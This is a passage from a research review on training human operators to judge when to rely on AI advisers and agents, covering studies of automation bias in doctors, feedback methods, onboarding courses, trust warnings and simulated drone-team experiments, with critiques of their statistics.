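Recent medical trials test people who have already taken a course on AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the experimenters had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

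Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the sound recommendations in the other three cases helped both groups equally, the gap in the faulty cases would have been about 28 points. The faulty advice also made doctors less likely to put the right diagnosis first.

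The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was presumably larger still, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors should also have been able to catch the errors. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes them as subtle but identifiable by a trained doctor.

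This is good evidence that 20 hours of instruction doesn't make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show whether the instruction helped, because both groups had received it. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 25. The registration required hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content but doesn't mention planted errors, so the course may have been more like the warning in Berlin than the practice there.

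In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then practiced on a case by ranking possible diagnoses, consulting a chatbot and ranking them again. Sixty-five became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Students in both groups could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The study had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture helped.

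Qazi's team then tried helping doctors at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three AI models of different families.

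Doctors with this help scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so their earlier training had left plenty of room for improvement. The trial can't separate the effects of the general accuracy figure and the traffic light, but the light seems more likely to have raised the scores, because it can flag a particular recommendation as doubtful.

No trial has yet tested whether planted failures in training make doctors less likely to accept wrong recommendations. Such a trial would give one group a course with faulty recommendations to catch, and another the same course with only sound ones. Suppose 20% of doctors would normally accept a particular wrong recommendation and the planted failures halved that. If each doctor were tested on one wrong recommendation, the trial would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The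 largest Berlin comparison had 44 per group. Testing each doctor on several wrong recommendations would allow smaller groups, but the comparison group might learn from them during the test, as the Berlin students did after a single missed alarm.

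## Feedback on decisions to rely on the agent

Trainees learn little from a planted failure if they never find out about it. After a decision, an instructor can give three kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback covers whether the final answer was right, and accuracy feedback covers whether the agent was right. Feedback on the decision to rely covers whether accepting or overruling the agent was the better choice, given what the trainee could have known at the time.

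Suppose the satellite system is right about 90% of images taken through light haze, while an operator who judges them without it is right about 60%. The operator ignores the system on 100 such images. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results on average are:

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 54 | 36 |
| System wrong | 6 | 4 |

Outcome feedback is favourable on 60 images, although the trainee would have been right on 90 by accepting every verdict from the system. It is most misleading on the six images where the trainee overruled the system and happened to be correct. Accuracy feedback helps because it shows the 36 images where the system was right and the trainee was wrong. But trainees see images one at a time, and overruling a good system still looks wise on the six images where the trainee was correct to do so.

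To judge the decision, the instructor has to compare similar cases and can then tell the trainee, "On hazy images the system is right 90% of the time and you are right 60%, so accept its verdict unless you can see a reason not to." This advice holds for all 100 images, including the six. The instructor should still ask why the trainee overruled the system, because doing so was a good decision if the trainee saw a truck that the system had missed, but not if the trainee only had a hunch.

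### How outcomes mislead

People sometimes replace good advice with worse answers of their own. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI's recommendations were 85% accurate. One group followed them 4.5 percentage points less often than the other and scored 2.7 percentage points lower. This implies that accuracy on the answers they changed fell by 60 percentage points (2.7 ÷ 4.5), from 85% to about 25%.

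In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice on 75% of trials. Participants overruled it on 30.5% of trials, and it had been right on about two thirds of those. They overruled 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart only slightly. They made the correct decision, either accepting correct advice or overruling wrong advice, on about 64% of trials, but would have reached 75% by accepting all of it. Richer displays raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only by making people accept more advice, both correct and wrong.

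Outcome feedback doesn't reliably fix this. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, had 1,511 people predict whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. Participants made a prediction alone, then revised it after seeing an AI's. Some learned each couple's decision before moving on to the next.

Ahn and colleagues had people make predictions about couples and measured trust by how far they moved towards the AI's prediction. Someone who moved from 40% to 55% after seeing the AI's 70% had moved half the way, which gave a weight of 0.5. Outcome feedback raised trust more reliably than explanations of the AI's reasoning, but it hardly improved people's predictions. Some people overshot the AI's figure and others moved away from it. People were especially likely to go against the AI if they had followed it on an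 earlier couple and it had done worse than their own first guess.

A single couple's decision is a poor reason to lose trust in the AI. If the AI gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of accepting and its probabilities are accurate, about three will decline. Each refusal looks like an error by the AI, even though the prediction was as good as it could have been.

### Lessons built from people's own mistakes

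In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed a course around groups of similar cases. They assumed that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones, and fall back on habit when nothing similar comes to mind. Their algorithm picks teaching examples one at a time, choosing the one whose lesson would prevent the most errors if the trainee applied it to similar cases.

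Trainees first answer an example themselves or hand it to the AI. They then learn the right answer and what the AI would have said. Next they see two contrasting examples and typical words from similar cases, to suggest where else the lesson applies. Finally, they write a rule for when to use the AI.

The test used reading questions on 11 topics and a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. Each of the three groups had 50 crowd workers. One group took the course, which had nine examples, and another had no lessons. Their scores were almost the same on a 100-point scale, 58.2 with the course and 57.6 without it. Unlike the trained group, however, the untrained group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, so the course may have helped more than it appears from these scores.

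Half of the trained group wrote rules that matched the AI's real strengths and weaknesses. They scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. People who can find the pattern may also be better at answering the questions, so the rules didn't necessarily cause the difference. People also didn't apply their rules consistently. When those with accurate rules handed a question to the AI, its answers averaged 53.4, not much above its overall score of 46.7. If they had used it only on the topics where it was always right, its answers would have scored 100.

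A third group practised on examples chosen by a different method and didn't get the contrasting cases. Only 14 of these 50 people worked out the right rules. Finding the rules was a hard part of the course, so the next version supplied them.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, began by recording how 25 people looked for traffic lights in blurred road photos, first alone and then with an AI's help. Software then converted each photo into a list of numbers, so that similar scenes had similar numbers. It searched for groups of similar photos in which a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would do better than people's existing habits of relying on the AI.

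Suppose one group has 100 photos of highways at night. The AI is right on 55 of them, and people working alone would be right on 75, but people use the AI's answer on 60, chosen more or less at random. They get 33 of those right, plus 30 of the 40 they judge themselves, or 63 in total. Ignoring the AI would give 75, a gain of 12. If people already ignored the AI on these photos, the gain would be zero and the course wouldn't need a lesson on them. The software adds a group if its gain is large enough, then searches again for mistakes that the existing rules don't prevent.

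A language model then describes each group in a sentence, using captions of 15 photos inside the group and five outside it. To test the sentence, the software finds the outside photo that fits it best and the inside photo that fits it worst, and the language model revises the sentence to account for both. In one example, the first description was of highways at night in various weather. Partly because of a photo of a busy city street at night, the final version specified an uncongested highway.

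Before the lessons, trainees read a card with the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of photo. In each lesson they judge a photo from one group, can use the AI's answer, and find out at once whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, the description, more photos from the group, and how accurate people and the AI are on it. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

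Mozannar and colleagues tested this on the traffic-light photos, with 50 people in each condition, and on multiple-choice questions answered with help from GPT-3.5.

| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, card only | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Full course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Practice and feedback without the rules | 80.4% | not tested |
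| Rules displayed during the test, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Full course and rules displayed during the test | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the photos, people who took the course did 5.4 points better than those who had only the card (p = 0.042, adjusted for the number of comparisons). They were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photo compared with 7.8. The course made no difference on the questions. The AI did about 20 points better than people on these, so using it was usually right, and it sometimes wrote in its explanations that it couldn't answer.

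People who received the recommendations without training were 5.2 points less accurate on the questions than people with the card alone, but did 4.2 points better on the photos. Both differences could have been chance (for the questions, p = 0.101 after adjustment). MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reported that the people without training did worse, which was true only of the questions. These results don't justify dropping written instructions, especially since three slides helped the busy volunteers in the rerouting study.

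It is also unclear how much the rules add to practice with feedback. The full course beat practice without rules by only 2.2 points, well within the range of chance, and the two courses drew on different groups of photos.

### What trainees learn from feedback after each answer

More recent experiments isolate the effect of feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and then reconsidered five of their answers with advice from an AI assistant. The assistant was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. Half of the students were told the correct answer after each question.

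These are the results for students who could discuss the questions with the assistant; the rest saw only a one-line hint.

| Switched to the assistant's wrong answer on the fifth question | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students became much warier of the bad assistant when they received feedback. Without feedback, its record of four wrong answers did not protect them, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

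But feedback also made students more likely to follow a good assistant when it was wrong. Students who had seen it proved right four times followed its fifth, wrong answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. They had learned how good the assistant was in general, but not how to spot a bad argument. Operators of a mostly reliable agent are in the same position, so they need feedback on what distinguished its wrong advice from its right advice.

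In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students rated the bad assistant as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But the bad assistant still persuaded 89% of them on the last question, compared with 90% for the good one.

People can learn finer distinctions if feedback is immediate and the agent gives them a usable clue. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was more numerous. The numbers were equal, so people could learn only from the AI's stated confidence and the feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time. Its confidence was a fair guide for some participants and consistently too high or too low for others. In all three of these groups, participants' accuracy rose from 55–62% in the first ten trials to 86–88%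 in the last ten.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which people mentally correct the AI's confidence. If *c* is the confidence it states and *v* is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then:

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is the weight they give to stated confidence. After each result, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. The average starting estimates were 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, so an answer given with 90% confidence seemed 89% likely to be right. If that answer turns out to be wrong and the person's learning rate is 0.18, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34. The person has mainly learned to give less weight to stated confidence. The next answer given with 90% confidence therefore seems only 76% likely to be right, while an answer given with 50% confidence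 seems 61% likely to be right, down from 65%.

This learning has limits. In another group, whose AI was more often right when it reported low confidence, 44% of participants never learned to use the pattern. Few real agents provide a clue as informative as the one in this experiment, which would have let someone who used it perfectly judge 97% of the answers correctly.

### Feedback straight away or afterwards

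To learn in this way, people have to connect each result with the advice that led to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when that is difficult. In their naval battle game, 26 people divided aircraft between attack and defence, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and each decision affected the ones that followed. A full game had 14 recommendations and one final score.

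Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one. But they often changed decisions that had little to do with the loss, and blamed the wrong adviser. The experiment had no comparison group that received immediate feedback on each decision, so it can't show how much of the confusion came from delayed feedback and how much from having two advisers.

Immediate feedback can improve performance during training but weaken it later. In *New Conceptualizations of Practice* (1992), Schmidt and Bjork argued that trainers pay too much attention to performance during training, when the aim is to do well later and in new situations. In experiments on learning simple movements, people who received feedback after every attempt did better in practice than people who received only a summary after a series of attempts, but worse on a later test without feedback. With constant feedback,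 learners may not have to judge their own attempts until the feedback stops.

Giving trainees the answer after every image is a concern because operators may never find out on the job whether a verdict they accepted from the agent was right. A trainee who always hears the answer can adjust to the last few results without learning to read the images.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) comes close to testing the argument with an automated aid. Its 251 participants took a test, practised with one of three kinds of help and took another test. The results are given as the share of possible improvement that people achieved. For someone who scored 50% on the first test, they correspond roughly to these scores:

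| Help during practice | Score during practice | Score on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation and explanation | 67% | 60% |
| Explanation as feedback | 58% | 66% |
| Minimal feedback | 58% | 59% |

People learned significantly more when the explanation came as feedback, but a trainer who looked only at practice scores would choose the AI recommendations. The recommendations did no harm, since the group that received them learned about as much as the group with minimal feedback. The result supports Schmidt and Bjork's warning about judging training by practice scores, but not the stronger claim that help can weaken later performance. It applies to learning the task itself, and learning when to rely on an AI might work differently.

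Debriefing after an exercise avoids interrupting it and lets the instructor look for patterns. Suppose a trainee overruled eight of the agent's 40 verdicts, and six of those eight verdicts were correct. If five of the six were about images taken under clear skies, the trainee needs to work on trusting the agent in those conditions. The instructor would have had trouble seeing this from any single decision. The instructor can also show each image again and ask what the trainee saw, so that the trainee doesn't have to guess which decision caused a poor final score.

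No study seems to have directly compared immediate feedback with debriefing for operators of autonomous agents. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from another field. Students engaged nine times as much with prompts to reflect on a single thing they had said, shown next to an AI's suggestion, as with prompts to reflect on the whole session. Trainees won't learn much from a debriefing they ignore, though more engagement doesn't necessarily mean more learning.

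For now, it makes sense to start with feedback after every decision, because the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned nothing useful about the assistant without it. Instructors can then move to a debriefing after each block of images, and finish with exercises in which trainees get no feedback until the end, as they would at work.

### Warnings while people use the system

All of this feedback depends on someone knowing the right answer. During real work, the right answer may not be known yet, so software would have to estimate whether the user's trust is justified. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a prototype of such software, a chatbot that helps with hiring, financial and legal tasks.

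The prototype keeps two scores between 0 and 1, one for the user's trust and one for how trustworthy the system is at that moment. The trust score depends mostly on whether the user accepts or rejects the chatbot's responses, and partly on the user's ratings. The software subtracts the system's score from the user's and displays a warning if the difference is above a threshold, set between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task. The warning tells the user to check the output carefully because the system can make mistakes. If the difference is equally far below zero, a message says that the system generally performs well and encourages the user to rely on it.

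In one legal session, a planted flaw lowered the system's score from 0.730 to 0.492 while the user's score was 0.876, leaving a gap of 0.384. At the next step, the user's score fell to 0.650, which reduced the gap to 0.158.

However, the system's score depended on a hidden observer, who planted the flaws, decided how serious they were and entered them into the software. "Over-trust" in this study therefore means that users trusted the chatbot more than the observer's entries justified. In real use there would be no such observer, and software that could recognise every flaw by itself could point each one out to the user.

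The starting score was also a problem. Ding and colleagues set it to 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, while the 15 participants started between 0.540 and 0.746. The software therefore classed all of them as trusting the chatbot too little before they had seen any of its responses. Someone sensibly cautious about a new tool would get a message encouraging them to rely on it.

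The warnings had little visible effect. At 26 steps, the software responded to over-trust with only a warning, and the user's score stayed the same at 21 of them. When the observer had the chatbot correct a flaw, the gap between the user's score and the system's score narrowed in all six cases of over-trust. But a correction automatically raised the system's score, so the gap could narrow without any change in the user. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose.

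A study of 15 people can show that the prototype runs and reveal faults in its design. The starting score put all 15 in the wrong category, and a larger sample would hardly make that fault clearer. But the study can't show whether the warnings improve decisions, because it had no comparison group without them. The observer also chose when to step in, often just after trust had dropped, when it might have recovered anyway. The log's 144 steps come from the same 15 people, so they are much weaker evidence than steps from 144 separate users. The study could also easily miss harm to a minority. If the warnings made one user in ten worse at judging the chatbot, a group of 15 would include no such user about 21% of the time (0.9^15 ≈ 0.206).

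Ding and colleagues don't claim to have tested whether the warnings work, and they want the next version to choose the type and timing of its interventions at random. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on a related idea, in which an assistant gave reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low and reasons for a different answer when trust was high. A comparison group received neither. Because those reasons concern the specific answer the user is considering, they are closer to the traffic lights that helped Qazi's doctors than to a general reminder to be careful. A trial of CRiDiT could use the same kind of comparison group and measure how often people accept right and wrong answers, instead of how far apart the two scores are.

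## Training communication and coordination

In a human-autonomy team, the operator judges the agent's output and also supplies information the agent needs. For example, a pilot agent can't plan its approach to a target until someone sends it the speed limit in the area, and a message that arrives two minutes late may be useless. Communication training aims to teach people to send such information before anyone asks for it.

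In their simulated-drone experiment, Johnson and colleagues compared this kind of training with training meant to keep trust in the agent calibrated.

### A drone team with a hidden human pilot

Each of the 30 teams had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. Their job was to fly a simulated drone to targets on the ground and photograph them. The 60 participants, from Arizona State University and the surrounding area, played the navigators and photographers. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a member of the research team following a script in another room.

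Each photo took three exchanges. The navigator told the pilot where the next target was and what limits applied there, such as a maximum airspeed. The pilot and the photographer then agreed on an altitude and speed that suited the camera settings. Once the drone was in range, the photographer took the picture and told the others whether it was good enough for them to move on.

To decide what to teach, the researchers studied the three most effective and three least effective teams from an earlier experiment in the same simulator. Teams had to pass information quickly between workstations when equipment failed. When the pilot failed, they had to notice the problem but keep working with the pilot. The researchers designed one course around each lesson.

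Coordination training taught timing, mostly by example. In a 40-minute practice mission, the pilot waited 20 seconds before sending information or asking for what it needed, compared with 60 seconds in the other groups. The slides for this group also explained what information each teammate had and encouraged people to share whatever was essential.

Johnson and colleagues expected the pilot's promptness to spread through entrainment, in which teammates come to match the timing and content of each other's messages. Earlier experiments had suggested entrainment could help or harm a team. A researcher playing an expert teammate seemed to improve communication throughout the team, while a real software pilot with limited language skills seemed to make its human teammates share less.

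Calibration training was meant to lower trainees' expectations without discouraging them. Its slides described the pilot as "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and explained that working with it took persistence. During the practice mission, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher told the trainees to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. The control group learned the same basic tasks, with some filler material and an ordinary practice mission.

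Every team then flew five 40-minute missions with the ordinary pilot. The first went smoothly, and each of the others contained two planted failures.

| Mission | Equipment failure | Failure involving the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The photographer's flight data disappears | The pilot doesn't understand messages and keeps asking for the same information |
| 3 | The pilot's flight data disappears | The pilot applies the wrong speed and altitude |
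| 4 | The photographer can't send messages to the pilot | The pilot loses some data and also leaves before the photographer has a good picture |
| 5 | All the participants' screens go off one after another | A simulated hijacker sends the drone to an enemy location while the pilot's messages say it is on course |

Teams had 5.5 to 10 minutes to deal with each failure and still get a good photo. The analysis left out the pilot's failure in mission 4 because that failure combined an equipment fault with a bad decision by the pilot.

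### What the two courses changed

Johnson and colleagues predicted that coordination training would help with equipment failures and calibration training with pilot failures. Neither prediction was right.

| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Calibration training compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery from equipment failures | No significant difference | No significant difference |
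| Recovery from pilot failures | Better (p = 0.024) | No improvement |
| Target efficiency | Higher (p = 0.007) | No significant difference (p = 0.173) |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No significant difference (p = 0.517) |
| Final trust in the pilot, single question | No significant difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Trust in the pilot, longer questionnaire | No significant difference | No significant difference |

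Target efficiency measures how quickly a team deals with each target. The score starts at 1,000 and loses a point for every second the drone spends close to the target, plus 200 points for a missed photo. A team that takes 90 seconds scores 910 with a good photo and 710 without one. The coordination group scored higher than the control group on this measure, but it did not score significantly higher than the calibration group (p = 0.160).

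Coordination training probably didn't help with equipment failures because teams had to find a new way to pass on information. If the photographer can't message the pilot, sending the message sooner doesn't help, and someone has to think of going through the navigator. The coordination group had practised only the usual three exchanges. Two of the three pilot failures in the analysis were misunderstandings, which teams could fix by continuing to send accurate information, and this was much closer to what the group had practised.

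More surprisingly, the calibration group did no better with those misunderstandings, even though its training had stressed persistence. Johnson and colleagues suggest that these trainees may have been able to recognise the failures but not known what to communicate to resolve them. The practice may also have been too narrow. Resending a message is the right response to a pilot that hasn't replied, but if the pilot has misunderstood, the team has to give it the correct figures again. If a drone has been hijacked, the team has to alert someone outside the team. Similarly, practice with missed alarms didn't help the spacecraft-cabin trainees catch wrong diagnoses.

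### Steady trust without better performance

After the first and last missions, participants rated their agreement with "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale. In the calibration group, the average rating was about the same both times, and it ended higher than in either of the other groups. Scores on an eight-item questionnaire about the pilot's benevolence, ability and integrity showed no such pattern. The training may have affected people's overall feeling about the pilot without changing their opinion of those qualities, or the difference on the single question may be due to chance.

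Johnson and colleagues think the ratings stayed steady because people had learned to expect failures and so lost less trust when they happened. This is plausible, but steady trust isn't necessarily well calibrated. The pilot made no planted errors before the first rating and was involved in four serious failures before the second. Someone who had expected a faultless pilot would have been right to lower their rating. The researchers didn't compare the ratings with the pilot's reliability, so they can't show which group's trust was better calibrated. The groups also differed significantly only on the second rating, so there is no clear evidence that the training achieved its aim of lowering people's initial trust.

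The coordination group trusted the pilot less at the end than the calibration group did, yet only the coordination group recovered from more pilot failures than the control group. One reason may be that calibrated trust was of little use in this task. Only the pilot could fly the drone, so a team that doubted it could either keep working with it or give up. Calibration training might help more in a job where the operator can overrule the agent, as the satellite analyst can, but this experiment couldn't test that.

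### How far to trust the results

The coordination group differed from the control group in both the pilot's behaviour and the slides. Johnson and colleagues mostly credit the pilot's example, but people may simply have followed the slides' advice to share essential information. A fourth group with the slides and a slow pilot would have separated the two explanations. The difference matters to trainers because slides are much cheaper than reprogramming an agent.

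Each group had only ten teams, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiment may have missed some effects. Experiments with more teams take a lot of time and staff. Each session lasted about seven hours, so the 30 teams needed about 210 hours in the simulator, with a researcher playing the pilot and others recording what the teams did.

The researchers also didn't correct their pairwise comparisons for the number of tests. As they argue, comparing pairs only after a significant overall test keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% with three groups, but this holds only for a single outcome, and they tested six. If the training had no effect on any of the six and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 26% (1 − 0.95^6).

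A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, which gives 0.0083. Only the overall result for the single trust question (p = 0.005) meets this threshold. The results for the anticipation ratio (p = 0.016), recovery from pilot failures (p = 0.036) and target efficiency (p = 0.041) do not. The standard is harsh for the ratio and efficiency, since the researchers had predicted that coordination training would improve both. The better recovery from pilot failures deserves more caution, because they had expected it from the other course.

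The efficiency result has another weakness. Its test has 934 degrees of freedom (roughly the number of independent pieces of evidence), but a comparison of 30 teams in three groups should have 27. The analysis apparently treated every target as separate evidence, although a good team will do well on most of its targets, so the true p-value is probably higher. The paper also reports that training accounted for 7% of the variation in scores once other factors were set aside, but its test statistic implies 0.7%, so the decimal point seems to be misplaced.

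The anticipation ratio has a smaller discrepancy, since its degrees of freedom match 33 teams instead of 30. Recalculating the overall test for 30 teams changes the p-value only from 0.016 to 0.017.

Unlike some real agents, the scripted pilot never learned from its teammates. A pilot that keeps asking for information it already has is also more like older software than a current language model. The failure in mission 3, when the pilot flew with the wrong settings and gave no warning, is probably closer to what today's operators will face.

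### When asking is better than telling

A team's anticipation ratio can fall for good reasons. A related drone study, listed with the paper by Johnson and colleagues in the US National Science Foundation's repository, compared high-, medium- and low-performing teams, also using a hidden human pilot. The best teams were better at adapting their communication to each failure, and requests for information were particularly important to success when something failed.

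Suppose a team has sent 60 items and made 40 requests, a ratio of 1.5, when the photographer's flight data disappears. The photographer makes 20 extra requests, and the navigator answers them all. The team has now sent 80 items and made 60 requests, so its ratio falls to 1.33 even though it responded correctly. An instructor who rewarded a high ratio would discourage people from asking for help when they needed it.

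The way the researchers counted messages could also have disadvantaged the calibration group. Repeated requests counted as pulling information, and these trainees had learned to repeat themselves if the pilot didn't respond. However, their ratio was not significantly below the control group's.

In another of the related studies, people sent more unrequested information to their human teammates when conditions got worse, but less to the supposed AI. Their trust also rose in the humans and fell in the AI. People may therefore stop keeping an agent informed just when it most needs the information, which suggests a more specific target for training. An overall team ratio can hide this problem, because extra messages between the humans can offset the ones the agent no longer gets. Instructors would do better to calculate a separate ratio for each pair of teammates.

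### Disrupting the routine

Perturbation training, which deliberately disrupts a team's routine, seems better suited to equipment failures. In *Training Adaptive Teams*, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) compared it with cross-training and procedural training for teams operating a simulated unmanned aircraft. They concluded that cross-training helped teams adapt, but that methods that target how team members interact, such as perturbation training, could help them adapt even more.

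In procedural training, a photographer might learn always to send the camera settings straight to the pilot, which works until the link between them fails. In perturbation training, the instructor cuts that link during practice, and the team has to discover that the navigator can pass the settings on. Next time, the instructor might cut a different link or take away someone's flight data, because a team that always faced the same failure could just memorise one workaround.

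Johnson and colleagues designed their coordination training as an alternative to this method, to see what they could achieve mainly through the agent's behaviour. Their results suggest that the two methods would work well together. Teams could first learn the normal exchanges from an agent that communicates promptly, then practise with one of the communication links cut. The researchers call for work on combining coordination and calibration training with perturbation training and cross-training.

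An artificial teammate may respond to a disruption differently than a human would. A human pilot who stops hearing from the photographer will probably wonder why and ask the navigator. An agent in the pilot's role might wait indefinitely, or reject camera settings from the navigator because its designers assumed that only the photographer would send them. Trainees could then fail even after finding a sensible workaround. Instructors should test each workaround with the agent before the exercise. If a reasonable one doesn't work, it may be better to fix the agent than to train people to compensate for the fault.

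### Swapping roles with a robot

A navigator who has tried flying the drone in cross-training will understand how hard it is to plan an approach without knowing the speed limit. Swapping roles with an agent is more difficult, because the agent also has to be able to do the person's job.

In *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues (2015) had people and robots learn a shared task by switching roles. According to MIT News, the researchers had to modify the robot's learning algorithm, because ordinary reinforcement learning uses only positive and negative rewards and the robot also needed to learn from demonstration, by watching the person do the robot's usual job. Switching roles let the person see how each role affected the other.

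Cross-training significantly improved objective measures of team performance compared with standard reinforcement learning. People also trusted the robot more and rated its performance differently. In the drone experiment, by contrast, trust and performance did not rise together.

But the robot was learning as well as the person, and a demonstration gives a robot much more information than a reward. A demonstration can show it where a part should go, whereas a robot told only that it put the part in the wrong place still has to work out the right one. Some or all of the improvement might therefore have come from a better-trained robot. Operators whose agents can't learn on the job would benefit only from their own learning, and this comparison doesn't show how large that benefit is. To measure it, researchers could have some people swap roles with a robot that doesn't learn, and give others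 the same amount of practice in their own role.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also discuss using the robot's learning to detect human errors. As the robot learns, its model of how the team should work ought to stabilize. If the model keeps changing, the person may be demonstrating the task inconsistently, or may be sensibly trying out different methods. An instructor could use this as a cue to ask what the person is trying to do.

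People can teach an agent without swapping roles. *A study into Human AI Co-Learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and van den Bosch, 2022) is the earlier of two Dutch rescue-robot studies. One group of participants did activities designed to help them learn about the robot. They learned what it didn't know or had got wrong, and how to change its behaviour by adding to its knowledge.

Their teams performed no better, but the skill may still be useful over a longer period. Suppose it takes two minutes to teach a robot to avoid mud, and each detour it then takes saves 20 seconds. The robot must take six detours to make up the time spent teaching it. A short exercise may end before then, while a team that works with the same robot every day would soon save time overall. An experiment on teaching agents should therefore run long enough for the time saved to exceed the time spent teaching.

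### Learning teamwork without the agent

Instructors could also teach general teamwork skills, the subject of *Teaming Up With an AI Agent*, before trainees work with a specific agent. These skills should outlast knowledge of the agent's weaknesses when the agent is updated, because operators can give any agent information it lacks and check that it has interpreted that information correctly.

Trainees may learn to work well with each other but leave the agent out. Wu and colleagues' guided trainees kept making requests to their agent, but the paper cites another study in which collaborative training without direct contact with the AI had a negative effect. One possible reason is that people who practise without the agent divide all the work among themselves, so using it later means disrupting a routine that already works.

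If a navigator and a photographer have to train without the pilot agent, they could still practice keeping a third team member informed. A person could play the pilot from a script, as in the drone experiment, or the trainees could write the messages they would have sent and find out later which ones the agent would have needed. They would also need time with the real agent to learn how it responds.

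### Practising with an artificial partner

Agents can also stand in for missing human teammates during practice, which would be useful because it is often difficult to get a whole team into a simulator at the same time. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, Chestnut Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with a two-player restaurant game.

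The waiter knows what customers like and how well they tip, and recommends a dish for each customer and an order in which to serve them. The chef cooks and is the only one who knows how many potatoes are left. Potatoes are especially useful but in limited supply, so the chef sometimes has good reason to ignore the waiter's advice. Since neither player has all the information, each has to learn how the other is likely to act.

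Fourteen people became experienced chefs by playing ten games each, in both the chef and waiter roles. Software sorted their games into three styles of play. The trainees all played as waiters. Three groups practised for 75 minutes, one with an experienced human chef, one with a program that imitated the human chefs, and one with a program that followed the waiter's recommendations whenever it could. The researchers didn't tell these waiters whether their partner was human. A fourth group had only the printed instructions.

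Finally, every waiter played three games with each of two human chefs. For waiters who had practised, only one of the two chefs had a style like their training partner's. Because the researchers had sorted the chefs by style, they didn't have to pair every waiter with every chef.

During practice, the waiters with human chefs earned the most in tips. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.13 more than those with the obedient program and 0.42 more than those with the imitator. In the final games, however, the four groups did not differ significantly, even though one had only read the instructions.

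This doesn't show that an artificial partner is as good as a human one. Practice with a human didn't clearly help, so the researchers had no training benefit to compare with the effect of practice with an artificial partner.

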